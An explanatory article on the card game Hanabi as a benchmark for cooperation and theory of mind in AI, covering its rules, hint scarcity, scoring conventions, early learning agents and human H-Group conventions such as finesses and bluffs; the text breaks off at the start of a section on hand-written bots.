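# Hanabi as a test of cooperation and theory of mind in AI

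## What is Hanabi, and what makes it hard?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see each other's cards but never their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza created the game, which came out in 2010 and won the Spiel des Jahres, the German award for the best board game of the year, in 2013. The name is Japanese for fireworks, and the players act as pyrotechnicians who build five displays, one per colour, by laying down cards in the right order. They share a single score and may exchange only a few restricted hints about the cards. AI researchers use the game to study cooperation under these conditions, especially since Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019).

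### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in red, yellow, green, blue and white. Each colour has ten cards: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five. The team tries to build one stack per colour, each rising from 1 to 5.

On each turn a player has to give a hint, discard a card or play a card. Passing is not allowed.

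A hint points out all of one teammate's cards of a chosen colour or rank. If the hint is red, the teammate also learns that their remaining cards are not red. Each hint uses one information token, and the team starts with eight. Editions differ on whether a hint can name a colour or rank that is missing from the hand. The official rules, which Baffier, Chiu and colleagues (2016) reproduce in *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards*, let a player tell a teammate that they have no blue cards. Bard and colleagues allow only colours and ranks that are present in the hand.

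A player who discards puts a card face up on the discard pile, draws a new one and regains one information token for the team. Players can discard only when the team has fewer than eight tokens.

A player can play a card without knowing what it is. If it is the next card of its colour, it joins that colour's stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. Either way, the player draws a replacement. When a 5 completes a colour, the team also regains one information token, unless it already has eight.

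The game ends when the team loses its third life, when all five stacks are complete, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one more turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so a perfect game scores 25.

### Three turns of a game

Ana and Ben have just dealt a two-player game. The table lists both hands from the oldest card to the newest.

| Moment | Ana's hand (only Ben sees it) | Ben's hand (only Ana sees it) | Stacks | Information tokens |
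|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white 4, red 1, blue 3, green 1, yellow 2 | blue 1, red 4, white 1, blue 5, green 2 | empty | 8 |
| Ana has hinted | unchanged | unchanged | empty | 7 |
| Ben has played | unchanged | red 4, white 1, blue 5, green 2, yellow 4 | blue 1 | 7 |
| Ana has discarded | red 1, blue 3, green 1, yellow 2, red 3 | unchanged | blue 1 | 8 |

Ana sees two 1s in Ben's hand and uses a hint to tell him which cards they are. Before the hint, Ben could not see 45 of the cards (the deck and his own hand), and 13 of those were 1s, so any card he played blind had a 29 per cent chance of fitting. Now he knows which of his cards are 1s, though not their colours. No cards have been played yet, so any 1 fits. He plays the older one, which turns out to be blue, and draws a yellow 4, which only Ana can see.

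Ana still knows nothing about her own hand. She discards her oldest card and finds that it was a white 4. The team gets its eighth token back, but only one white 4 remains. If the players lose that one too, white stops at 3 and the highest possible score drops from 25 to 23.

Ben cannot be sure that the other 1 in his hand is safe to play. Twelve 1s are still out of his sight and two of them are blue, so there is a one in six chance that the card is a second blue 1 and playing it would lose a life. He can't learn more from the literal content of Ana's hint, which is what it states under the rules alone: which cards have the named rank and which do not. But he could also consider why she chose this hint. She could see both cards, and might have chosen another move if one of them were useless. Implicit communication is the information that partners infer from a player's choice of one move over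 another.

Both players know the stacks, the discard pile and which of Ben's cards is the 1. Each also knows that the other knows these things, and so on without end, which makes them common knowledge. Only Ana knows that Ben's 1 is white, and only Ben knows that Ana holds a red 1. When choosing a move, each has to consider that the other sees different cards.

Later in a game the odds can be much worse than one in six. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives the example of a card that hints have narrowed down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5, when the red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. The possible copies that the holder can't see are one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, one blue 5 and two blue 4s. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s can be played. If no hint gives information about the rest of the hand, the play has a three in eight chance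 of succeeding, even though the player knows something about both the colour and the rank.

### Why hints cannot identify every card

More hints would settle such doubts, but the supply is short. Suppose that two players are heading for a perfect game. Of the 50 cards, 25 end up on the stacks and the other 25 are spare. The team would like to discard every spare card, because each discard pays for a hint, but the deck runs out too soon. At that moment the players hold ten cards between them and have one turn each, so they can play two of the ten and the other eight stay in their hands. This leaves 25 − 8 = 17 discards. The team also has its eight tokens from the start and gains four from completed colours, since completing the fifth ends the game. In total:

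8 + 17 + 4 = 29 hints.

Bard and colleagues give this derivation, and Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, constructed a game that reaches the limit. Their players use the first eight tokens, then play 22 cards, completing four colours and bringing the fifth to 2. They also use the four tokens they gain by completing those colours. Next they discard a card and give a hint, and repeat this pair of turns until they have done it 17 times. Playing the fifth colour's 3 then empties the deck, and they play its 4 and 5 on the last two turns. The game lasts 71 turns, and Grooten and colleagues prove that no perfect game can last longer.

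The limit of 29 hints applies only to perfect games. Grooten and colleagues also describe an 89-turn two-player game in which nobody plays a card, and the players give 47 hints and score nothing. A perfect game with more players allows fewer hints, because more cards are in players' hands when the deck runs out. The same calculation gives a limit of 25 hints for three or four players and 22 for five.

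The team has to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank, which makes 50 facts. At one fact per hint, 29 hints cover little more than half of them. One hint can point at several cards, so full identification is not strictly ruled out, but each hint would have to supply on average about 1.7 new facts about cards that the team later plays. Hints in practice seem to fall short of that. In the two-player games between people and hand-written agents that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, the agents' hints pointed at 1.5 to 1.8 cards on average, depending on the agent, and only 44 to 59 per cent of those cards were playable at the time, though some of the others will have become playable later. To get all 29 hints, the team must also make 17 discards without losing a card it needs, and players cannot see the cards they discard. Some hints therefore go to protecting cards, above all the 5s,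 which have no second copy.

A team can partly get around the shortage by playing cards that it has only half identified, as Ben did with his blue 1. It can also use conventions, which are shared understandings that give a move a meaning beyond what it literally states. For example, a certain kind of hint can mean that the teammate should play the newest card it points at. The Hanabi guide on Board Game Arena, an online platform for board games, also attributes the need for conventions to this shortage. It warns that different groups use different conventions and that a game goes badly when teammates read the same hint differently.

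Hidden cards are only part of the difficulty. Baffier and colleagues studied a solitaire version in which one player sees her whole hand and knows the order of the deck. Deciding whether she can complete every colour is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all cases without the computing time growing extremely fast as the deck grows. The problem remains NP-complete even when she can hold only two cards and no card has more than two copies. The theorem covers decks of any size and doesn't measure how much work a 50-card deck takes, but it shows that choosing which cards to keep can be difficult even without the need to communicate. Some shuffles also make a perfect game impossible, for example when all the 1s are at the bottom of the deck.

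### Two ways to score a lost game

Average scores from different Hanabi studies are often not comparable, because researchers disagree about how to score a team that loses its third life. Some give it zero (strict scoring), while others let it keep the points it has made so far (partial scoring).

The official rules in Baffier and colleagues prescribe a score of zero when the players lose all their lives. Another published rule sheet, titled *Hanabi*, has the players "lose the game" and gives no score. Bard and colleagues chose zero and noted that much of the earlier research had counted the cards played before the failure. Recent benchmarks still differ. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) and *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, use zero. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a benchmark for language models, defines the score as the sum of the highest cards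 on the stacks and lists no exception for lost lives.

If a team finishes eight of ten games with 20 points and loses the other two with 15 points on the table, its average is 16 under strict scoring and 19 under partial scoring. The scoring rule also affects which move is best. On the last turn of a game, a team might have 18 points on the table, one life left and a card with a 90 per cent chance of fitting. Playing the card raises the expected score to 18.9 under partial scoring but lowers it to 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 under strict scoring, so under strict scoring the player does better to discard.

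In real data the difference can decide which kind of team looks better. Fukushima and colleagues computed both averages for three sets of two-player games:

| Team | Games | Strict average | Partial average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 425 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Two hand-written agents | 4,900 | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| A person and a hand-written agent | 2,040 | 7.2 | 12.1 |

The mixed teams trail the pairs of agents by 3.5 points under strict scoring, but under partial scoring the difference is 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The scoring rule matters because 57 per cent of the mixed games ended with a third lost life, against 26 per cent of the games between agents. These figures describe particular collections of games, in which the agents follow designs from 2017. Far stronger agents have appeared since, and every game that the pairs of agents lost involved one weak program named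 Flawed.

A published average can sometimes be converted, at least roughly, from one scoring rule to the other. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), 20 people played two-player games with a learning agent. They averaged 15.75 under partial scoring and lost 45 per cent of the games. Under strict scoring, the same games would have averaged at most 13.75, and only if every game that wasn't lost had earned a perfect score.

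### One reward, many deciders

In decision theory, Hanabi is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The state of the game consists of the order of the deck, all hands, the stacks, the discard pile, the tokens and the lives. Each player observes only part of the state and chooses moves alone. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing moves, which Hu and colleagues write as π(a | τ), the probability of taking action a after the history τ of the agent's own observations and actions. All players receive the same reward, and the aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, J.

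Grooten and colleagues compare Hanabi with poker and the board game Pandemic. Poker also has hidden cards, but its players compete. Pandemic's players share a goal and can all see the position. Hanabi combines a shared goal with hidden cards. It is also a large game, with about 10⁵⁶ distinguishable orders for the deck alone.

Because all players share the same reward, none has a reason to deceive the others. But J depends on every player's policy, written J(π¹, π²) for two players, so a policy's value is defined only when the partner is specified.

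Self-play trains or tests an agent with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any conventions, since they all give and interpret hints the same way. Cross-play tests an agent with partners it was not trained with, often agents from separate training runs. If two runs produce different conventions, their agents can score high in self-play but very low in cross-play with each other.

Ad hoc teamwork means playing with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement. The partners may be learning agents, hand-written programs or people, and a good player should adapt to them. Bard and colleagues proposed an easier form of this test, in which the agent can first study ten games that its future teammates have played with each other.

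Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem, in which an agent must play well on first meeting with agents trained independently by the same method. Hu and colleagues explain the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. The nine look alike, so strangers who choose among them at random match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. Without talking, both can single out only the 0.9 lever, so they earn 0.9 every time if they choose it. An agent trained in self-play never picks it. It settles on one of the nine, which earns a full point with its copy but usually nothing with a separately trained partner, because that partner has usually settled on a different lever.

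In zero-shot coordination, partners have prepared to meet a stranger and have used the same reasoning to do so. An agent can't assume this in ad hoc teamwork or when it plays with a person. Hu and colleagues still recommend cross-play as an easy first check before any test with people. They argue that an agent that fails with others trained by the same method is unlikely to succeed with humans.

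## Why was Hanabi proposed as a challenge for AI?

By 2019, computers had reached superhuman skill in chess, Go and two-player poker. Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi because the approach behind those successes works against opponents but is not guaranteed to work with partners.

### What changes when players share a score

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Programs for such games typically look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they are interchangeable, so the players' expected results stay the same even if each follows a different equilibrium. A program that finds any equilibrium policy therefore has a guaranteed minimum expected result, whoever the opponent is.

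Hanabi also has equilibria, but some are much better than others, and strategies from different equilibria may not work together. In experiments by Bard and colleagues, one agent learned to use colour hints to show that its teammate's fourth card could probably be discarded. Another used the choice of colour to show which card its teammate could play. Either convention can work if both players share it, but a player who confuses the two will play cards that the partner wanted discarded. In another equilibrium, nobody signals and nobody pays attention to signals. Neither player gains by changing alone, because the partner would ignore any new signals and isn't sending any to interpret.

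Players who learn by trial and error can't easily escape such a position, because the meaning of a signal depends on all the other situations where a player would give it. Suppose exactly one of Ben's cards is playable, and it is equally likely to be his newest or his oldest. Ana gives a rank hint in both cases, and Ben always plays his newest card, so he succeeds half the time. They would succeed every time if Ana gave a rank hint for the newest card and a colour hint for the oldest, and Ben played the card that each hint indicated.

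Now Ana tries a colour hint once, when Ben's oldest card fits. Ben doesn't know what she means, plays his newest card as usual and loses a life, so the experiment appears worthless. But if Ana always gave colour hints for the oldest card, her rank hints would also become more informative, because Ben would know from them that his newest card fits. Testing a single changed move doesn't reveal this effect, or what would happen if Ben changed his response.

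Reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, commonly explore by making occasional random moves. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these random moves also make all of a player's moves less informative to the partner.

Hanabi also has no separate channel for communication. In some earlier research, learning agents could exchange messages that had no direct effect on the task, known as cheap talk. In Hanabi, every signal is also a move that changes the game, so agents have to learn to communicate and play at the same time.

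Bard and colleagues observe that beginners point out playable cards in their first game and confidently play cards they can only partly identify. They see this as a sign of theory of mind, which means reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions to explain or predict their actions. They admit that its role is hard to quantify, but expect agents with similar abilities to work better with people. *LLM-Hanabi*, which tested language models on the game in 2025, gives a related reason for using it: players have no motive to deceive, so the test isolates reasoning about a partner.

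### The Hanabi Learning Environment

To make experiments comparable, Bard and colleagues released the Hanabi Learning Environment, an open-source program written in Python and C++. On each turn it gives the agent a string of bits describing what the agent can see, and the agent returns a number representing a move. A turn takes about 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so an agent can play millions of games. The program also includes tiny versions of Hanabi for finding errors in code, such as one with two colours, two cards per player, three information tokens and a single life.

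By default, the environment keeps past hints in the agent's input. If a teammate tells an agent that its first card is red, the input continues to show that this card is red and that the other cards the agent held at the time are not. Bard and colleagues chose this default because people tend to find remembering cards a dull distraction, and they provide an option to switch it off.

However, the environment records only the literal content of hints. An agent needs its own memory to consider why a teammate gave a hint several turns ago instead of making another available move. Only one of the first two learning agents had such a memory.

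Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the environment's repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023.

### Two proposed tests

Bard and colleagues proposed one test for teams that can prepare together and another for strangers.

The self-play test has two divisions, one that limits an agent's training to 100 million steps and one that allows unlimited training. Each turn by any player counts as one step. Bard and colleagues chose the limit so that the learning agents of the time could reach a decent score, and encouraged researchers to aim for far fewer steps. Bellemare, one of the co-authors, equates 20 billion moves with roughly 300 million games in the launch announcement, *A Cooperative Benchmark*. At that rate, 100 million moves make about 1.5 million games. A person taking 30 seconds per move would need 95 years to play them without a break.

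Researchers were to report results separately for each number of players. They were to show the learning curves of all training runs and, for the best run, give the average score, the spread of scores and the share of perfect games over at least 1,000 games.

In the ad hoc test, the teammates come from a pool that the agent has never met. After studying ten of their games, the agent takes the place of one teammate for a single game, and then the tester wipes the agent's memory. Each team needs at least 1,000 such trials, using at least 100 different sets of sample games. In games with more than two players, copies of one partner fill all the other seats, because otherwise a poor result might be due to two partners who don't understand each other.

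The sample games make this a test of whether the agent can recognise a convention by watching it. Bard and colleagues asked only that the partners play in diverse ways. They did not supply a standard pool of partners, but expected others to publish suitable collections later.

### How the first learning agents did in self-play

Bard and colleagues tried both divisions of the self-play test. For the limited division, they adapted Rainbow, an agent known for its results on Atari video games, which estimates how many points each possible move will bring. Their version had no memory beyond the last move, and training it took about seven days on one graphics processor.

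For the unlimited division, Bard and colleagues built the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, which adjusts its policy directly, using an estimate of the expected score as a baseline. A recurrent network retains information from earlier turns. They trained 30 to 50 learners in parallel and adjusted their settings during training. Each learner took about 20 billion steps, 200 times as many as Rainbow. They estimated that training a group of 30 took 100 processor-years, though they think this is probably too high. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) gives the training budget as 10 billion steps, but Bellemare also gives 20 billion.

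The table shows the average score of the best run in self-play under strict scoring, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Agent (2019) | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, 100 million steps | 20.64 (2.5%) | 18.71 (0.2%) | 18.00 (0%) | 15.26 (0%) |
| Actor-critic, 20 billion steps | 22.73 (15.1%) | 20.24 (1.1%) | 21.57 (2.4%) | 16.80 (0%) |

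The actor-critic agent did better at every team size, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the extra training, since the agents also differ in memory and learning method. The best hand-written bots did better than both agents at every team size. A third learning agent, the Bayesian Action Decoder, did better than those bots with two players, the only team size its developers tested.

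More training did not seem likely to help, because the actor-critic agent's learning curves had levelled off for every team size except four players. That difference may be why it scored lower with three players than with four. Bard and colleagues concluded that the agent had reached a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although much better policies exist.

To see how common this was, they trained 50 two-player agents independently with the same fixed settings. About a third scored below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving. Thirty independent four-player runs also ended with widely different scores. The table gives only the best run, so it doesn't show this variation.

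Rainbow's training runs all produced similar strategies. Its agents mostly gave rank hints, typically to show that the newest card was playable. In two of the two-player agents that Bard and colleagues examined, a hint about 1s, 2s or 3s led the partner to play its newest card about half the time. They suggest that the runs were similar partly because Rainbow has so little memory, which leaves it fewer conventions to choose from. The other reason they suggest is that early in training the teams lose all their lives in every game, which earns zero under strict scoring, so each run starts by learning that every move is worth almost nothing.

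These scores are no longer the best for learning agents. Before the end of 2019, Hu and Foerster reported better self-play results for every team size from two to five players, and later agents have come close to perfect scores.

### How hard is the problem in theory?

Some of the game's difficulty doesn't come from playing with partners. In the solitaire version that Baffier and colleagues proved NP-complete, the player only has to decide which cards to keep. This would be easy if the deck had one copy of each card, because she would have to hold every card until she could play it, and a single pass through the deck would show whether her hand was large enough. A deck with a single colour is also easy, even with duplicates. The problem becomes hard when cards of several colours have to share the space in her hand and she has to choose which copies to keep.

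Dividing the decisions among several players adds another difficulty. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares planning problems by who decides and what they can see. A single agent that sees the whole state can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the known exact methods take exponential time.

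Hanabi belongs to a class of problems, Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents, that Bernstein and colleagues proved to be NEXP-complete. No method can solve every problem in this class in polynomial time, and exact solutions probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) attributes part of the gap to what an agent has to remember. A single agent can condense everything it has seen into one estimate of the current state, but several agents with different observations generally have no such shared summary.

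The proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows how this makes planning hard. They describe a game in which two agents each see the position of one square on a huge grid and have to name a tile for it. Neither knows which square the other sees. To avoid a penalty, they must name the same tile if their squares are the same, and matching tiles if their squares are neighbours. To avoid the penalty for every pair of squares, their policies have to contain a valid tiling of the entire grid. The right answer for one square therefore depends on the answers for all the others, much as the meaning of Ana's rank hint depended on when she would give a colour hint.

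This theorem concerns finding the best possible policy for the hardest problems in the class, and Hanabi may not be one of them. Hand-written bots already come close to perfect scores with three or more players, so the theorem doesn't explain why the first learning agents did badly.

### What later researchers kept

Later researchers used the environment and the self-play test more than the rest of the proposal. Grooten and colleagues, who built on the environment, observed in 2022 that most Hanabi research, including their own, was still about self-play.

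Researchers adopted the limit of 100 million steps less consistently. Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, kept it and used the released Rainbow agent as their baseline. Their agent beat that baseline by two points in five-player self-play. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) instead reports 2 million updates of the agent's network, each based on 128 game histories, which can't be converted directly into turns played. Its experiments cover only two-player games, as is common in later work.

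The ad hoc test changed most. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note that the test's details had remained open and that researchers had turned to the narrower problem of zero-shot coordination. They proposed testing how quickly an agent adapts while playing with an unfamiliar partner. They add up the differences between the best achievable score and the actual score in each game. If the best achievable score is 25, an agent that averages 15 over 100 games has a total shortfall of 1,000 points.

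In two-player experiments, agents needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained with other methods. Even with careful tuning, none adapted well without thousands of games. Bard and colleagues had proposed giving agents ten sample games.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* returned to hidden partners in 2025. Its partners are human proxies, agents trained on human games to stand in for people in tests. The organisers keep them on a server so that nobody can train against them, and researchers must register an experiment in advance to receive 1,000 test games. Researchers get 3,079 games between people from the same online community, instead of ten games by the particular partners. All of those people use the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that players combine in different ways, so the partners are probably less varied than the pool Bard and colleagues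 had in mind. The challenge covers only teams of two and three players, the sizes for which the organisers had human games.

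## How do expert human players signal more than a hint says?

Even beginners play a card that a hint has only partly identified, because their teammate had little other reason to use a hint token on it. They can also learn something from whether the teammate names a colour or a rank. In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player holds a playable red 1 and an unplayable yellow 1. A hint about 1s would point at both, so the teammate names the colour red. The player can infer that her red card is playable, and perhaps also that one of her other cards is an unplayable 1.

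This reasoning helps less when a hint points at several cards, or when the teammate only wants to prevent a discard. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls casual games at a summer maths camp where a hint meant "play all" and players worked through their cards from left to right. The games felt chaotic to him. He now plays with the H-Group, an online community with a much more precise system.

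H-Group started in February 2016, according to its *About* page, and plays on the website Hanab Live. Its members agree on their conventions before a game and publish them online. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* trained its human proxies on games from Hanab Live.

### What a hint means in the H-Group conventions

An H-Group player with no better move discards their oldest card that hasn't received a hint. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* calls this card the chop. Everyone knows which card the player will discard next, so teammates can concentrate on protecting it.

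H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* divides normal hints into play hints and save hints. A play hint means that a card is playable, or will be once teammates have played the cards that come before it. A save hint means that the player should keep a card. It must include the chop, which is the card the player would discard next, and that card must be a 5, a 2 with no other copy visible, or the last remaining copy of a card the team still needs. Players must hint the rank to save a 5 or one of these 2s.

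Sometimes a hint could mean either "play this card" or "save this card." H-Group describes a blue hint on a player's chop, the card he would discard next, when the next blue card needed is the 2 and a blue 4 is already in the discard pile. The hinted card could be a playable blue 2 or the last blue 4. The player should keep it either way, but he can't play it safely until he learns more.

When a hint points at several cards, the play or save message applies to only one of them. That card is the chop if the hint includes it. Otherwise, it is the newest of the hinted cards that had no earlier hint.

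The other cards also matter because of a rule called good touch, under which players should only give hints about cards the team will eventually play. This rule would settle Ben's doubt about his second 1 in the earlier two-player game. If Ana follows it, she doesn't point at two copies of the same card, so he can play the second 1 with confidence. Players sometimes break the rule by mistake, and a teammate may then have to spend another hint, which H-Group calls a fix clue, to correct the false impression.

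### A finesse, turn by turn

A perfect three-player game allows at most 25 hints, and the team has 25 cards to play. If each hint led to only one play, none would be left for protecting cards from being discarded. A finesse eases this shortage by getting two cards played with one hint.

Ana, Ben and Cara are midway through a game. The red stack is at 2 and the others are at 1. The team has two tokens, and no card in their hands has had a hint. The table lists each hand from oldest card to newest.

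| Player | Hand |
|---|---|
| Ana | yellow 4, green 3, white 3, blue 4, yellow 5 |
| Ben | white 4, yellow 3, blue 5, green 4, red 3 |
| Cara | blue 4, white 3, red 4, yellow 3, green 3 |

Ana sees that Ben could play his red 3 now and that Cara could then play her red 4. She hints red to Cara. The hint points only at the red 4, which is not Cara's chop, so it must be a play hint.

On his turn, Ben sees that Cara's card is a red 4, which can't be played yet. If Ana hasn't made a mistake, somebody must have the red 3. Ben doesn't see it in Ana's hand or Cara's, so it must be in his own. He would first play any card that an earlier hint had marked as red or as a 3, but he has none. By convention, the missing card is then his newest one without a hint. He plays it, and it is the red 3.

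Cara has seen Ben's red 3 all along, but she didn't know the rank of her own red card. It could have been the other red 3, which was ready to play, or the red 4, which needed Ben's card first. She infers that it is the 4, because Ben probably wouldn't have played an unknown card if she held the red 3. She plays it, and the red stack rises to 4.

H-Group's *The Finesse* describes the move with the same two red cards. Ana's hint gave only the colour of Cara's card. The players inferred that card's rank, and the colour and rank of Ben's card, from what they could see and from the assumption that Ana had a reason for her hint. Direct hints would have required two tokens, one for each card.

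Ben has to act immediately, even if he has another card to play or a good hint to give. If he does anything else, Cara will conclude that she has the red 3.

### How a bluff differs

Ana can also bluff Ben. Suppose that his newest card is a white 2 instead of the red 3, and that nobody has a red 3. Ana can still hint red to Cara. Ben sees the same cards as before, so he again concludes that his newest card is the red 3 and plays it. It is actually the white 2, which can also be played.

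Cara sees Ben respond to a red hint by playing a white card. Playing a white card can't make a red card playable, so she concludes that her own card is still one step away from playable, which makes it the red 4. She keeps it until someone plays a red 3. Ana has used one token to get one card played and identify another for later.

A bluff deceives a teammate, although everyone shares the same score. H-Group's *Level 11*, the page that teaches the move, allows this deception only if the next player immediately reveals the truth, and calls it a fib. It forbids deceptions that would last longer, which it calls lies.

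The page illustrates the danger with a four-player example, adapted here to Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan. The red and blue stacks are at 1, and Ben has a card that he knows is a 2. Ana hints red to Dan, pointing at a red 3. Ben concludes that his 2 must be red and plays it. It is actually the blue 2, which can also be played. Cara is only slightly surprised, since Ben might have worked out that he had the blue 2. She still can't see a red 2, so she decides that she must have it and plays her newest card, which is the blue 5. The team loses a life and can no longer complete the blue stack. The H-Group blames the player who gave the hint.

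Players also need a way to tell bluffs from finesses. Before playing, the next player always assumes a finesse. If he sees the missing card in the right position in someone else's hand, he leaves the play to that player. After a blind play, everyone checks whether the card played leads to the hinted card. If it does, the hint was normally a finesse. If it doesn't, and the hinted card could be one step from playable, the players treat the hint as a bluff.

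### When one player does not know the convention

The finesse depends mainly on Ben. If he doesn't know the convention and discards, Cara will play her red 4, thinking it is a red 3, and the team will lose a life and one of its two red 4s. If only Cara is unfamiliar with finesses, the move can still succeed. She may assume, as a beginner might, that a hint means "play this", and the red 4 will be playable by her turn.

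The bluff depends more on Cara than on Ben. Ben will play the white 2 even if he has never heard of bluffs, because he thinks the hint is a finesse. But if Cara takes the red hint as a simple request to play, she plays her red 4 when the red stack has only reached 2, and the team loses a life.

Even if Cara understands the bluff, Ben may cause trouble on his next turn. Under the rules for finesses, a player who was promised a red 3 keeps playing his unhinted cards, from newest to oldest, until it appears. If Ben doesn't know about bluffs, he will play his green 4 next, which doesn't fit either.

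The H-Group handles such differences in knowledge by sorting its conventions into 25 levels. The group's *Learning Path* asks newer players to state their level before a game, and everyone else should then use only the conventions of that level. Simple finesses belong to level 1 and bluffs to level 11. The group recommends playing at least 100 to 200 games before trying bluffs. It also warns newcomers that rushing to learn everything is "actively harmful" and that higher-level strategies don't make someone a better player.

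Some of the levels in between give meaning to discards. A player who discards her chop when she could play a card she knows is playable is warning of an emergency. If the team has no tokens left and the next player's chop is playable or the last copy of a needed card, that player must not discard it. Near the end of a game, a player may discard her second-newest card for no apparent reason to tell a teammate to play his own second-newest card. Such signals normally earn a token instead of using one up as a hint does.

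### Where systems clash

Players on Board Game Arena have written down their own conventions, including one the site calls "Finesse" that resembles the H-Group's. Players who use it treat the oldest unmarked card as safe to discard and assume that every marked card will become playable. But they save cards with rank hints, while the H-Group also allows colour hints to save the last copy of any card except a 5. In the earlier example of the blue hint on the chop, a partner who uses Finesse could take the hint as a request to play. If the card was the last blue 4, playing it would lose the team both the card and a life.

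The two groups also draw different conclusions from a bluff. In Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, Cara's red card could be any red card the team still needs, whereas an H-Group player normally assumes it is the one after the next red card to be played.

The systems sometimes disagree about who should act. In *Layered vs. reverse bluff*, a discussion on the site's forum, players consider a four-player game in which nobody has played a card yet. Dan hints yellow to Ana, pointing at a yellow 2 that she already knew was a 2. Ben's newest card is a green 1. According to one player's summary, Ana should play her newest card under the H-Group's advanced rules, but under another bluff convention she should wait and let Ben play his.

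Referential Sieve, another system for two-player games, differs more fundamentally because a hint usually carries a message about a different card from the one it points at. A colour hint means that the partner should play the next newer card, and a rank hint means that the next older card is safe to discard.

An example from *safe actions*, a page of Referential Sieve's documentation, shows how this could go wrong with an H-Group partner. The deck has purple cards instead of white ones, and the purple stack is at 4. Ana hints purple to Ben, pointing at his second-newest card. Both systems use good touch, so Ben knows the card is the purple 5. An H-Group player would play it immediately, but in Referential Sieve, Ben first has to play his newest card, which he may know nothing about. If Ben follows Referential Sieve but Ana follows the H-Group and meant only the 5, he may lose a life by playing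 the newest card. If Ana uses Referential Sieve and Ben follows the H-Group, he scores with the 5 but misses the other play.

Referential Sieve also reverses the order of discards, so players discard their newest card first. The documentation's *Basic Principles* page says a player can protect that card by giving the partner something safe to do instead. The partner then draws a replacement, which becomes the newest card and the next to be discarded. If the newest card is useless, the player should let the partner discard it first. An H-Group player wouldn't see any threat to a valuable card in the newest position, and might let a Referential Sieve partner discard it.

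According to *2p review*, a comparison by players, Referential Sieve's hints convey more information about a hand, while the H-Group's direct hints are better at avoiding duplicates and lost lives.

### What is arbitrary and what is not

Some conventions are arbitrary, like the choice among the nine identical levers in the earlier example, and work as long as everyone follows the same one. H-Group players add new cards on the left, so they discard from the right and play unknown cards from the left. MIT ESP's *Hanabi II* (2023), a handout for a Hanabi class, reverses these directions. A player who mixes up the two conventions will discard cards that should have been played.

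Other conventions follow from the rules. The deck has only one 5 of each colour, so every system needs a way to protect the 5s. The handout labels a 5 hint on the chop "Universal", but attributes hints about cards that can only be played after others to the H-Group. Hint tokens are scarce, so the good touch convention avoids wasting them on useless cards. It appears in the H-Group's system, in Referential Sieve and on Board Game Arena.

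The choice of which card to discard first is partly arbitrary. A player who knows nothing about her cards can tell them apart only by position, so a convention about them has to refer to their order. Discarding the oldest makes sense because teammates have had the most opportunities to point it out, and if none of them did, it is probably dispensable. For a finesse, the newest card is a natural choice, since its arrival can explain why a teammate gives the hint now and not earlier. But players using Referential Sieve discard their newest card first, and the system still works, so other conventions are possible despite these reasons.

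Bard and colleagues argue that players could understand a finesse without any agreement, by asking why a teammate would give such an odd hint. This reasoning can tell Ben that he holds the red 3, but not for certain which of his five cards it is. Bard and colleagues also say that the card must be in a predictable position, such as the newest.

At higher levels of the H-Group system, players rely more on memorised codes. If Ana gives a colour hint that points at a 5, and Ben would have to play two or more unknown cards before that 5 became playable, he should play his second-newest card instead. Other unusual hints call for the third- or fourth-newest card. Ben might work out that Ana wants something unusual, but he can't know which card to play unless he has learned the code.

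## How do hand-written bots reach almost perfect scores?

The programmer of a hand-written bot builds conventions into it, so the bot doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. Some programmers have used conventions like those of human players, and others have used a mathematical code in which one hint carries a separate message for every teammate. Bots that use the best of these codes average close to a perfect score in games with four or five players, but they do much worse with two.

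### Bots with human-style conventions

SmartBot, by the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer, tracks what everyone at the table knows about each player's cards. Bard and colleagues explain that this lets it work out what else it knows from its own view of the game.

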